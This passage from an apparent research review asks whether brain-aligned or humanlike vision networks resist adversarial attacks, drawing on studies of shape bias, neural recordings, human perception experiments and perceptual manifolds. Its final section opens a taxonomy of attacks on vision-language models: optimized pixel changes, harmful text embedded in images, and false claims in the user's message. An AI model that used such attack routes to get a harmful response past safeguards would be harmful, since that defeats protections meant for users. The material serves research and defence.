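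Adversarial training raises shape bias, and the adversarially trained networks in the 2020 VOneNet study predicted V1 responses to textures better than all the others. A modest number of such networks among the 118 could therefore produce both correlations, even if neither shape bias nor resemblance to V1 makes a network robust. Repeating the analysis without adversarially trained networks would test this. When Gavrikov and Keuper did so for 48 versions of ResNet-50, shape bias no longer correlated significantly with robustness.

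Chance is a less likely explanation. With 106 benchmarks, about five would pass the usual 5% significance threshold at each budget even if none had a real connection with robustness. But false positives would be scattered across unrelated benchmarks, and the best predictors share an obvious theme.

Because the survey by Hoak and colleagues used small perturbation budgets, many of the models they rank as more robust may offer no useful protection. Piper and colleagues, for example, tested a VOneNet that looked fairly robust at 1/255 but was almost defenseless at the standard 4/255.

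### Measures of resemblance that disagree

The weak averages are less surprising because the measures of resemblance agree poorly with each other. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures across 80 models and found an average correlation of only 0.198 between two measures. A model can therefore be among the most humanlike on one measure and among the least on another. For example, the two models with the highest overall Brain-Score ranked 71st and 75th on the neural benchmarks.

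Brain-Score's overall score is a plain average, and the behavioral scores vary more than the neural ones, so behavioral scores alone explain 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, while neural scores explain 33.33%. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ordering had a correlation of only 0.47 with the old one. A survey that compared overall Brain-Score with robustness could easily reach a different conclusion if it averaged ranks instead.

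They also examined two measures from outside Brain-Score. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least fits with the others, and the model is scored on how well distances between its internal representations predict that choice. This score correlated more strongly with V1 benchmarks than with other tests of behavior, which is surprising because the task concerns what objects mean. The other measure compares the parts of a picture that a model relies on with those that people rely on. It did not correlate significantly with anything else, but only 42 models had all the scores, and the researchers corrected strictly for the number of comparisons, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.5 to count as significant.

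Another problem is that when a measure adjusts models before scoring them, the model with the best score may not be the one that works most like people. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices by applying a linear transformation to each network's representations. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, refitted all 20 to those choices, and checked which predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, the network that had generated them predicted them best less than 80% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

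### A U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that more resemblance is not always better. They studied few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new category from a handful of examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the truck?" The student interprets each answer using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree about a share ε of such questions, each answer carries this much information:

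C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Here ε is a rate of disagreement, not a perturbation budget. At 10% disagreement, each answer carries about 0.53 bits. At 30% it carries only 0.12, and at 50% it carries no information. At 90% it carries 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. Learning should therefore be easiest for students who agree with the teacher very often or very rarely.

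To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 ImageNet models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Few-shot learning followed the predicted U shape, and accuracy on sketches and on renditions such as paintings and toys followed it more weakly. They also looked at ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-A for groups of five models, chosen by three measures of agreement with people.

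| Measure of agreement | Five most humanlike | Five closest to average | Five least humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of similarity ratings (Pearson) | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| Correlation of their ranks (Spearman) | 46.83% | 12.30% | 21.80% |
| Agreement on sets of three images | 44.56% | 18.35% | 29.99% |

These groups also show a dip in the middle, but the researchers claim the U-shape only for few-shot learning and for sketches and renditions.

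The theory does not fully explain the data. It puts the low point at 50% disagreement with people, the level expected by chance from a model whose similarity judgments were unrelated to theirs, but the middle group in the experiment consists of average models. A model on the far side of the theoretical U would have to reverse human judgments systematically, and a model can easily be the least humanlike of 491 without doing that. The good results of the least humanlike models may have more to do with their design. All the models in the BEiT family of transformers had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples.

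The "natural adversarial examples" in ImageNet-A are unaltered photographs that happen to be hard. Nobody optimized them against the model under test, so none of these results is evidence about attacks. The paper's conclusion that humanlike models are less susceptible to "adversarial attacks" goes beyond what it measured.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest a theoretical link between humanlike representations and robustness, since an adversarial example is in effect an object chosen so that a model and a person represent it as differently as possible. But they measure average agreement. If a model agrees with people on 99% of randomly chosen comparisons, an attacker can still look for the other 1%.

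### Retraining on similarity judgments

Models can also become more humanlike after their main training, which is a better test of cause and effect than comparing models that differ in many ways. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about 1,854 photographs of objects. If S is the similarity between two of the model's representations, the probability that it picks the truck from a cat, a dog and a truck is:

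p(truck) = exp(S of cat and dog) / [exp(S of cat and dog) + exp(S of cat and truck) + exp(S of dog and truck)]

If the cat and dog have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs have 1, the model picks the truck 79% of the time. The researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a linear transformation of its final representations to make these probabilities match people's choices. A simple version of the transformation maximized the match. Another version, gLocal, also had to preserve which images were close neighbors. The table shows the results for one version of CLIP.

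| Representations | Agreement with people on the odd one out | Few-shot accuracy | Score for detecting unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.71% | 67.71% | 90.16% |
| Simple transformation | 60.13% | 47.62% | 92.79% |
| gLocal | 60.05% | 69.91% | 95.19% |

Making a model match people on one task can make it considerably worse at others. The two transformed versions are equally humanlike on this measure, but their few-shot accuracies differ by 22 points. The simple version distorts fine distinctions that the odd-one-out task hardly uses, and only 12.2% of images keep their nearest neighbor, compared with 76.3% for gLocal.

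Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changed the networks themselves, using a method they named AligNet. They fitted a large "teacher" model to the same human choices and used it to generate as many artificial judgments as they wanted about sets of three ImageNet photographs. They then fine-tuned several other models to reproduce those judgments. *Nature* has since published the work, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us*.

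AligNet made the models much more humanlike on a new set of odd-one-out questions. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice 36.09% to 57.38% of the time, and the fine-tuned models matched it 65.70% to 68.56% of the time. Individual people agreed with each other only 61.92% of the time, because a majority is easier to predict than a single person.

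The fine-tuned models also gained up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, which, like the test used by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, consists of hard natural images. Neither of the papers by Muttenthaler and colleagues includes an optimized attack in its main experiments. The gLocal method seems unlikely to help much against such an attack, because it leaves the underlying network unchanged. An attacker can still move that network's features just as far, and the transformation can only reduce how much this affects the final answer.

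AligNet has a better chance of being robust. It moved images of the same everyday category closer together and images of very different things, such as lizards and fruit, farther apart. The result resembles the small, well-separated clusters that Shao and colleagues credited for the robustness of their brain-guided networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could test them with AutoAttack. If they were no more robust than the originals, the geometric explanation would look considerably weaker.

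### Retraining on the parts of a picture that people use

Another kind of human data has faced a real attack. In 2022 Fel and colleagues introduced the neural harmonizer, which trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. The human data come from ClickMe, a game that produced maps of the important regions in nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs. These maps highlight the faces of animals, for example, and the wheels of cars. The network's own map comes from its gradients, which indicate how strongly each pixel affects its answer. Training adds the difference between the maps to the usual objective:

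total loss = classification loss + λ × sum over several scales of |network's map − human map|² + penalty on large weights

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, trained 14 networks this way and attacked them together with 283 others. They searched for the smallest overall change that made PGD succeed on each of 1,000 photographs, and they call the average size of these changes the perturbation tolerance. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on clean images. Both averages exceed 10, the largest change allowed in the search, so the paper seems to use two different scales. The ratio is probably still meaningful, and it suggests that the harmonizer gave about 60% of the tolerance that adversarial training did.

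However, the attack had only three steps, and a longer one might find smaller changes that fool the networks. Another result suggests that three steps were too few. The most accurate ordinary network, a very large transformer, appeared to be about as tolerant as the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, although it had no defense. Across the whole collection, tolerance rose with ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.70). Large networks may be harder to fool, or a short attack could be worse at finding their weaknesses.

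Gradient masking is a particular concern with the harmonizer because its training directly reshapes the gradients that PGD follows. The training concentrates them on the monkey's face, so a short attack will mostly alter the face, even if a smaller change to the background would have worked better. Linsley and colleagues report a similar pattern with a slower and more thorough attack, but only in a very small experiment. Square Attack would be a useful check because it uses no gradients.

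They see a second benefit in attacks that fall on the parts of an image people look at. If an attack distorts the monkey's face, a person is more likely to notice it or be misled too, which makes the attack less useful. Attacks on the harmonized networks fell on these parts more than attacks on any of the other networks did. But an attacker can alter a face too faintly for anyone to see, so the location of the change helps only if the networks' tolerance is genuine and attackers have to make changes large enough to notice.

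### Pictures that split robust classifiers

Robustness might also make a network humanlike, even if it is uncertain whether being humanlike makes a network robust. Reznik and colleagues designed the most demanding test of this, using pictures to which two adversarially trained classifiers assign different labels with high confidence.

A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of whether it divides the world into categories as people do. Two classifiers and a person may all call a picture a lion, yet draw the boundary between lions and golden retrievers in very different places. These differences appear only near the boundaries, where few photographs lie. A picture that one classifier calls a lion and the other calls a race car is much more informative, because at most one of them can agree with the person.

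To find such pictures, the researchers used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of two categories into an image. An evolutionary search generated 22 candidates per round and moved toward the better ones for up to 500 rounds, minimizing:

−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the probability the first classifier assigns to category A, and p₂(B) is the probability the second assigns to category B. If both are 0.9, the total is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, the total is 2.31, so a low total requires both classifiers to be confident. The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

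The four classifiers formed six pairs. For each pair, the researchers used all 56 ordered combinations of two categories from a list of eight, such as lion, container ship and race car, and kept the three best pictures for each combination, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture and said how certain they were.

| Whose answers predicted a person's choice | Agreement |
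|---|---|
| The majority of the other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| The four classifiers, on pictures made to split them from a rival | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four classifiers, on pictures made to split two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |

The four figures in the second row must average 50%, because two classifiers disagree on each picture, but individual figures could have been far from 50%. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues generated artificial human answers from one classifier's own predictions, and that classifier matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. A truly humanlike classifier would have matched the human answers in nearly every disagreement, lowering the other classifiers' figures, but none of the real classifiers did.

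Ambiguous pictures do not explain the result. Where all ten people gave the same answer, the four classifiers still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched theirs more than 92% of the time.

The second and third rows of the table show why choosing pictures to split a particular classifier from its rival makes for such a harsh test. The same classifiers did roughly 15 to 20 points better on pictures aimed at other classifiers. Like an attack, the search targets a specific classifier's mistakes. Other models don't make many of those mistakes, so a test with pictures made for other models would miss them.

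People might have individual blind spots too, but nobody can show one person thousands of candidate pictures and keep adjusting them until that person errs. The 17 classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures therefore allow a fairer comparison. They still agreed with individual people 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so on these pictures they were no closer to each other than to people.

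Among the 17 models, agreement with people was not significantly related to robustness under PGD, clean accuracy or size, although only a strong relation would have been detectable with so few models. The comparison also lacks ordinary classifiers. In earlier work by Golan and colleagues on simpler images, when an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one disagreed, people usually agreed with the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training may well bring networks closer to people, then, and still leave a wide gap.

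The gap is consistent with how adversarial training works. It trains a classifier to keep its answer constant within a tiny distance of each training photograph, but gives no direct guidance about images farther away, including these pictures. Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers that learn what each category looks like, as well as how to label it, might do better. Some did on small images, but nobody has tried this test on them with ImageNet.

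### Robust networks and monkey brains

Two observers can be equally accurate and still find different pictures difficult. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compare observers in this respect. For a pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in a network's internal representation that best separates the two. Each picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, which shows how strongly the picture looks like a car to the network. They do the same with recordings from a monkey's brain, then correlate the two sets of positions within each category. The correlation is high if the cars that look slightly like planes to the network also look that way to the monkey.

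Noise in the recordings would lower the result, so they split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and correct for how well the halves agree:

corrected correlation = average correlation between observers / √(agreement of A's halves × agreement of B's halves)

The averages are geometric means. If the correlation between the monkey and the network is 0.3, and the correlation between halves of the data is 0.5 for the monkey and 0.9 for the network, the corrected correlation is about 0.45.

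The recordings came from 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two macaques, which had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

| Observers compared | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| A monkey and an ordinary ImageNet network (43 networks) | 0.29 |
| A monkey and an adversarially trained network (9 networks) | 0.27 |
| A monkey and a network trained on more data (13 networks) | 0.24 |
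| Two adversarially trained networks | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to each other, even when their architectures differed, but no more similar to the monkeys. The networks seem to have converged on a solution that differs from the monkeys'. With only two monkeys, 0.57 is a rough estimate of how similar two brains usually are, but the gap between the networks and the monkeys is large.

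The same ordinary pictures of objects are hard for different robust networks, but these networks agree poorly on Reznik and colleagues' pictures. The results differ because researchers chose the images differently. A deliberate search can find pictures on which two robust networks disagree, even when they are highly similar on ordinary ones. Similarly, a network can match people on ordinary photographs and still fail on attacked ones.

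Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reached a similar result with a different method. They tested how well 135 networks could predict the responses of IT neurons in two monkeys. The 15 networks trained to resist noise or adversarial examples predicted these responses no better than other networks of similar accuracy. Six networks trained with the neural harmonizer did clearly better than all the rest. The recordings cover only 14 pictures per monkey, shown at many positions, and come from areas that respond strongly to faces. ClickMe maps also tend to highlight faces, which might have given the harmonized networks an advantage.

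These results show only a partial link between resemblance and robustness. In both the VOneNet study and the work of Kong and colleagues, adversarially trained networks resemble V1 more closely than ordinary ones, but they do not seem to resemble IT any more closely or to sort objects into categories as people do. But when Shao and colleagues trained networks to match human brain scans, matching later visual areas made the networks more robust than matching V1. A match to later areas may help a network resist attacks, but adversarial training evidently provides more robustness without one.

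### Straighter paths through video

One property does connect human vision with adversarially trained networks. As a video plays, each frame is a point in the space of pixel values, and the sequence of points forms a very crooked path. In 2019 Hénaff and colleagues found that the path is straighter in human perception, which might make it easier to predict what comes next. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured the same thing in networks. If xₜ is the representation of frame t, the step from the previous frame is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

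cₜ = arccos[ vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (|vₜ| × |vₜ₊₁|) ]

If three frames lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the angle is 0°. If the third frame lies at (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90°. Averaging the angles over the video gives one number for each layer of a network.

Ordinary image classifiers made the path traced by a video's frames more crooked than it was in the original pixels. Adversarially trained classifiers always had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened video more were also more accurate under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants. Adversarial training plausibly straightens paths because neighboring frames differ only slightly, and the training stops slight differences from pushing the representation in unrelated directions. As a practical benefit, an adversarially trained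 ResNet-50 also gave steadier predictions from one frame to the next.

Networks designed to cope with corrupted or slightly shifted images did not straighten video as adversarially trained networks did. A VOneNet straightened it within its simulated V1, but the added noise then made the path far more crooked, and the later layers did not undo this. Even without the noise, the path became more crooked after the V1 stage. Harrington and colleagues infer that straight paths come from adversarial training and not from robustness in general. The VOneNet is a weak example, though, because it keeps so little of its robustness at standard attack budgets.

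Segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of the whole image, are a better example. Adversarial training made their paths only slightly straighter, and these remained more crooked than the original video. This makes sense because the correct pixel labels change whenever something moves, even though the label for the whole scene usually stays the same.

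## How robust primate vision is, and how far networks are from it

The defenses described so far assume that primate vision resists adversarial changes. Everyday experience shows only that people ignore changes designed to fool networks, which is weak evidence because a change designed for one network often fails on another. A fair test would target the visual system itself, but nobody can compute gradients through a brain.

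### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) got around this by attacking an artificial stand-in for the neurons. The researchers recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex, each of which picked up several neurons. The stand-in was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an added layer that predicted each site's response to an image. They used PGD to find small changes to photographs that would raise or lower the predicted response as much as possible. They then showed the monkey the original and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each, and retrained the stand-in on the recorded responses. They repeated this cycle over six days. When the changes were held to the smallest size limit, the attacks had 2.7 times as much effect on the last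 day as on the second.

The budgets limited the overall length of the change, measured with pixel values from 0 to 1. In a 224 × 224 image, a change of length 1 spread evenly alters each value by about two thirds of a brightness level. People who compared such an image with the original noticed the difference 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The usual per-pixel budget of 4/255 allows a length of up to about 6.1.

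For each site, the researchers calculated:

sensitivity = average over images of [largest |r(x + δ) − r(x)| found] / σ

Here r is the response and σ is its standard deviation across unaltered photographs. Dividing by σ allows a neuron's spikes per second to be compared with a network's arbitrary units. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the last layer before the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the usual view of primate vision. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. A better attack on the monkey could only widen this gap, because the one used relied on an imperfect stand-in, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients. This is why Guo and colleagues say that adversarially trained units may already be as robust as biological ones.

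Small changes could also override a site's preference for certain object categories. With changes of average length 4, a photograph from a site's least preferred category drove it as strongly as photographs from its most preferred category. At a length of 10, the response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category, although the altered photograph usually looked nothing like the photographs in that category.

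### How a sensitive neuron fits with a stable percept

If IT neurons are this easy to disturb, it is odd that monkeys and people seem to see so reliably. Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate object recognition is less robust than it looks, or the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage of processing.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is no paradox, because a system can be more or less robust than its individual parts. They assume the altered images did not fool the monkey. If so, the results show that IT doesn't represent an object's category in a few specialized neurons, but they don't show how robust vision is as a whole.

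To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the brain tells cats from dogs by averaging 1,000 neurons, each of which responds one standard deviation more strongly to cats, with the boundary halfway between. An attack that moves one neuron by five standard deviations moves the average by 0.005, only 1% of the way from a typical dog to the boundary. But an attacker could target the average by pushing all the neurons slightly in the same direction, much as tiny pixel changes add up in a linear classifier. The comment explains why an attack on one site need not change what the monkey sees, but it doesn't show that an attack on the monkey's decision would fail. Neither group tested what the monkey saw.

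*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, targeted about ten IT sites at once. The researchers chose a pattern of activity across the sites and searched for image changes that would produce it. In three monkeys, activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about 2.6 times as far as in unwanted directions. Four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. Because the image changes were almost invisible, the researchers suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, but they did not test perception either.

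Brain scans, by contrast, seem to show that human vision resists images designed to fool networks. In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three people as they looked at photographs altered to fool AlexNet. Activity from V1 onward largely followed what the people saw, so the altered photographs produced patterns similar to those produced by the originals. However, the changes were designed for AlexNet, so the study doesn't show how the brain would respond to changes designed to fool it.

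These findings also make brain alignment harder to interpret. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, used a range of networks to predict human brain responses to faces, bodies and scenes. The networks predicted ordinary responses about equally well, but image changes too small for people to notice could drastically shift the standard networks' predictions. The predictions of adversarially trained networks were much more stable. The researchers count this against the standard networks because they assume real brain responses would stay stable. The monkey recordings suggest that real responses also shift, though less. If the brain gets its stability from later stages, a network trained on IT recordings could reproduce the neurons' sensitivity without whatever corrects it.

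### Attacks on people

Several groups have tested what people report seeing, in papers including *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), and *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023).

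| Experiment | Viewing time | Budget | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 to 71 milliseconds | 32/255 per pixel value | About 4 to 9 points more errors than with the same perturbation upside down |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Unlimited | 2/255 per pixel value | 52% of choices went the attacker's way (chance is 50%) |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 200 milliseconds | Length 30, or about 20/255 per value if spread evenly | About 90% of answers no longer matched the original category |

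Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Their 38 participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more errors with these perturbations than with upside-down versions, which were equally strong but didn't fool networks, so the extra errors weren't simply due to a noisier picture. In another condition, both answers were wrong. People asked whether an airplane was a cat or a dog chose "dog" more often than chance when the image had been altered to make networks classify it as a dog.

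People with unlimited time generally got these images right. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may protect against attacks. They also suggest that attacks designed on networks without feedback may not carry over to people who have time to use it. But Veerabadran and colleagues, who appear to report the same experiment, added an untimed version with cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% when the perturbation was turned upside down. They caution that such large perturbations may hide important parts of the picture.

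Their main experiments used smaller changes and measured a subtler effect. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelet, each altered toward a different category, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. Across budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, people favored the version altered toward "cat" roughly five to seven percentage points more often than chance, a reliable but tiny effect. At 2/255, a network that had not been used to design the changes gave the answer the attacker intended 85.3% of the time. When people named the object in a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16/255.

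Researchers had earlier disputed how much such experiments show. Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate the labels networks give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement between people and networks was weak and fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. This objection is weaker against the omelet experiment, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which category they were asked about.

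Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found much larger effects by using an adversarially trained network to design the changes. Their participants picked one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. With changes of length 30, the researchers could make people report a category chosen in advance 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same length designed on an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Blending in part of a photograph from the chosen category didn't work either. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that time for feedback protects people.

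### What a perfect copy would inherit

A model that saw exactly as people do would share these weaknesses. An attacker could change its answer about 90% of the time with a perturbation of length 30. The model might do worse than people appear to, because an attacker could compute gradients through it, whereas every attack on people has had to use a stand-in for human vision. Any attack found with the model's gradients would also work on people.

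A changed answer at this budget may not be a mistake. If a picture of a dog now looks like a bird to nearly everyone, "bird" may be the right label. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who argue that an attacker allowed a change of length greater than about 20 can fool people simply by pasting in another object. A length of 30 is enough to change a patch of 35 × 35 pixels by half the brightness range. The failure of blending suggests that not every crude method works, but it doesn't settle which label is correct.

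At the standard budget of 4/255, or a length of about 6, people are probably fairly robust. When Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested smaller changes, they could push more than 10% of answers to a chosen category only when the length reached about 9. The low error rates that Veerabadran and colleagues found at up to 16/255 may overstate human robustness, since adversarially trained networks design much more effective changes than ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also found that, when the attack on the network also went through a stand-in, people needed changes about twice as large as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did to be disrupted equally often. This is a rough measure of the possible gain, which would be worthwhile but much smaller than the gap between an ordinary network and a person.

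This doesn't mean that adversarially trained networks see almost as people do. A network can find changes that affect people even if it agrees with them only in part. Reznik and colleagues found that four adversarially trained networks matched people's choices only about as often as expected by chance on pictures designed to elicit disagreement.

On tiny images, the limit may be close to the standard budget. Fort reports that his successful attacks on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. Benchmarks count such cases as errors, so a perfectly humanlike model would not reach 100% robust accuracy there.

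### The images a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks are still very far from human vision, and that a single geometric property explains why. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all possible images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

perceptual manifold = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

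To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is more than 90% confident that it sees, say, a cat. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions, the participation ratio is:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3, or 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

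A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. For real photographs of one category it was about 10, and another estimate gave about 20. On ImageNet, where the maximum is 150,528, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP's set for a string of gibberish was about as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

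The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment". In their account, a network's "cat" set fills so much of the space of images that every picture of a dog lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move the picture into the set.

### The distance formula

They illustrate this with a simple model in which the set is a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately:

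(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

R is the ellipsoid's effective radius, the root mean square of its semi-axes. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. The second term covers the ellipsoid's d directions. In those, the image is typically √(d/6) from the center and the ellipsoid extends to R, so only the distance beyond R counts.

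Salvatore and colleagues draw the semi-axes evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 508.7 and the second is zero, because √(20/6) is about 1.8, which is less than R. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. The paper gives about 50 for this case, because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, while the short axes of a real ellipsoid leave the image farther outside. Without that simplification, the result is about 52.

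The second term also shows that high dimension alone doesn't bring the set close. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with an effective radius of 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional one, so the set's size matters as much as its dimension. Even a squared distance of 52 means changing each pixel value by about 33/255, four times the usual CIFAR budget. The model therefore illustrates a trend but doesn't produce adversarial examples at realistic budgets.

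### The test on 18 networks

If the theory is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and similar ones on ImageNet. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and their samples were recognizable as those animals. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

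However, the link between dimension and distance is partly built into the method. The search starts from noise and stops at the first image that the network accepts. If the network is easy to fool, the search stops almost immediately, while the sample is still essentially noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, which is almost exactly the ordinary network's figure.

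A 90% confidence cutoff is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. The cutoff therefore excludes most photographs from a robust network's set but not from an ordinary network's. This alone would make the robust network's set smaller and harder to reach.

One network in the sample fits the theory poorly. It had 43.21% robust accuracy, yet its set for frogs had a participation ratio of 3,016, so a network can become considerably more robust with almost no reduction in dimension for some categories. As with shape bias, adversarial training may produce both robustness and lower dimension without one causing the other. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. A much better test would be to train a network to do that without adversarial training,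 and then attack it.

### Photographs are only part of what people recognize

The comparison with human vision is also uneven, because it includes any image a network accepts, however strange, but only photographs for people. People also recognize cats in line drawings, paintings, fog and heavy noise, and a fair comparison would include those.

Adding noise to images can greatly raise their participation ratio. Suppose the photographs of a category have a participation ratio of 10, and someone adds random noise with twice their standard deviation. With 3,072 numbers per image, the ratio rises to about 230, close to the 250 of the most robust networks. People would probably still recognize some of these images, though perhaps not with 90% confidence. Strictly speaking, the human set has all 3,072 dimensions, since a clear picture of a cat remains one after a tiny change in any direction. A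 set with only 20 dimensions would have no robustness, because almost any change to an image would move it out of the set.

The experiments on people also show that distances between photographs are a poor guide to how close human categories are to each other. The difference between two ImageNet photographs typically has a length of about 130, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo could often turn a photograph into an image that people assigned to a chosen category with a change no longer than 30. Images that people call "dog" can therefore be much closer to a photograph of a crab than photographs of dogs typically are.

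A large mismatch between networks and people would remain after a fairer comparison, because ordinary networks classify as cats, with high confidence, images that look like static to people. Its size is unknown, and to measure it researchers would have to run the same search on people that they run on networks, starting from noise and using people's answers to guide each step toward an image that people would call a cat.

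## Brain alignment and attacks on vision-language models

A classifier only has to label a picture, while a vision-language model also has to generate a response and either comply with the accompanying request or refuse it. The model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of features, and a language model, which takes in those features along with the user's text. An attack can make the encoder misrepresent the picture, or it can get a bad response from the language model even when the encoder represents the picture well. Humanlike perception would mainly help against attacks on the encoder.

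Asking what a person would see helps to separate these cases.

| Attack | What a person sees | Does the model have to misperceive the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized pixel changes | The original picture, perhaps with meaningless noise | Yes |
| Harmful text in the picture | The text | No, it has to read the text correctly |
| A false claim about the picture in the user's message | A picture that contradicts the claim | No, though a poor view of the picture might make the model easier to persuade |

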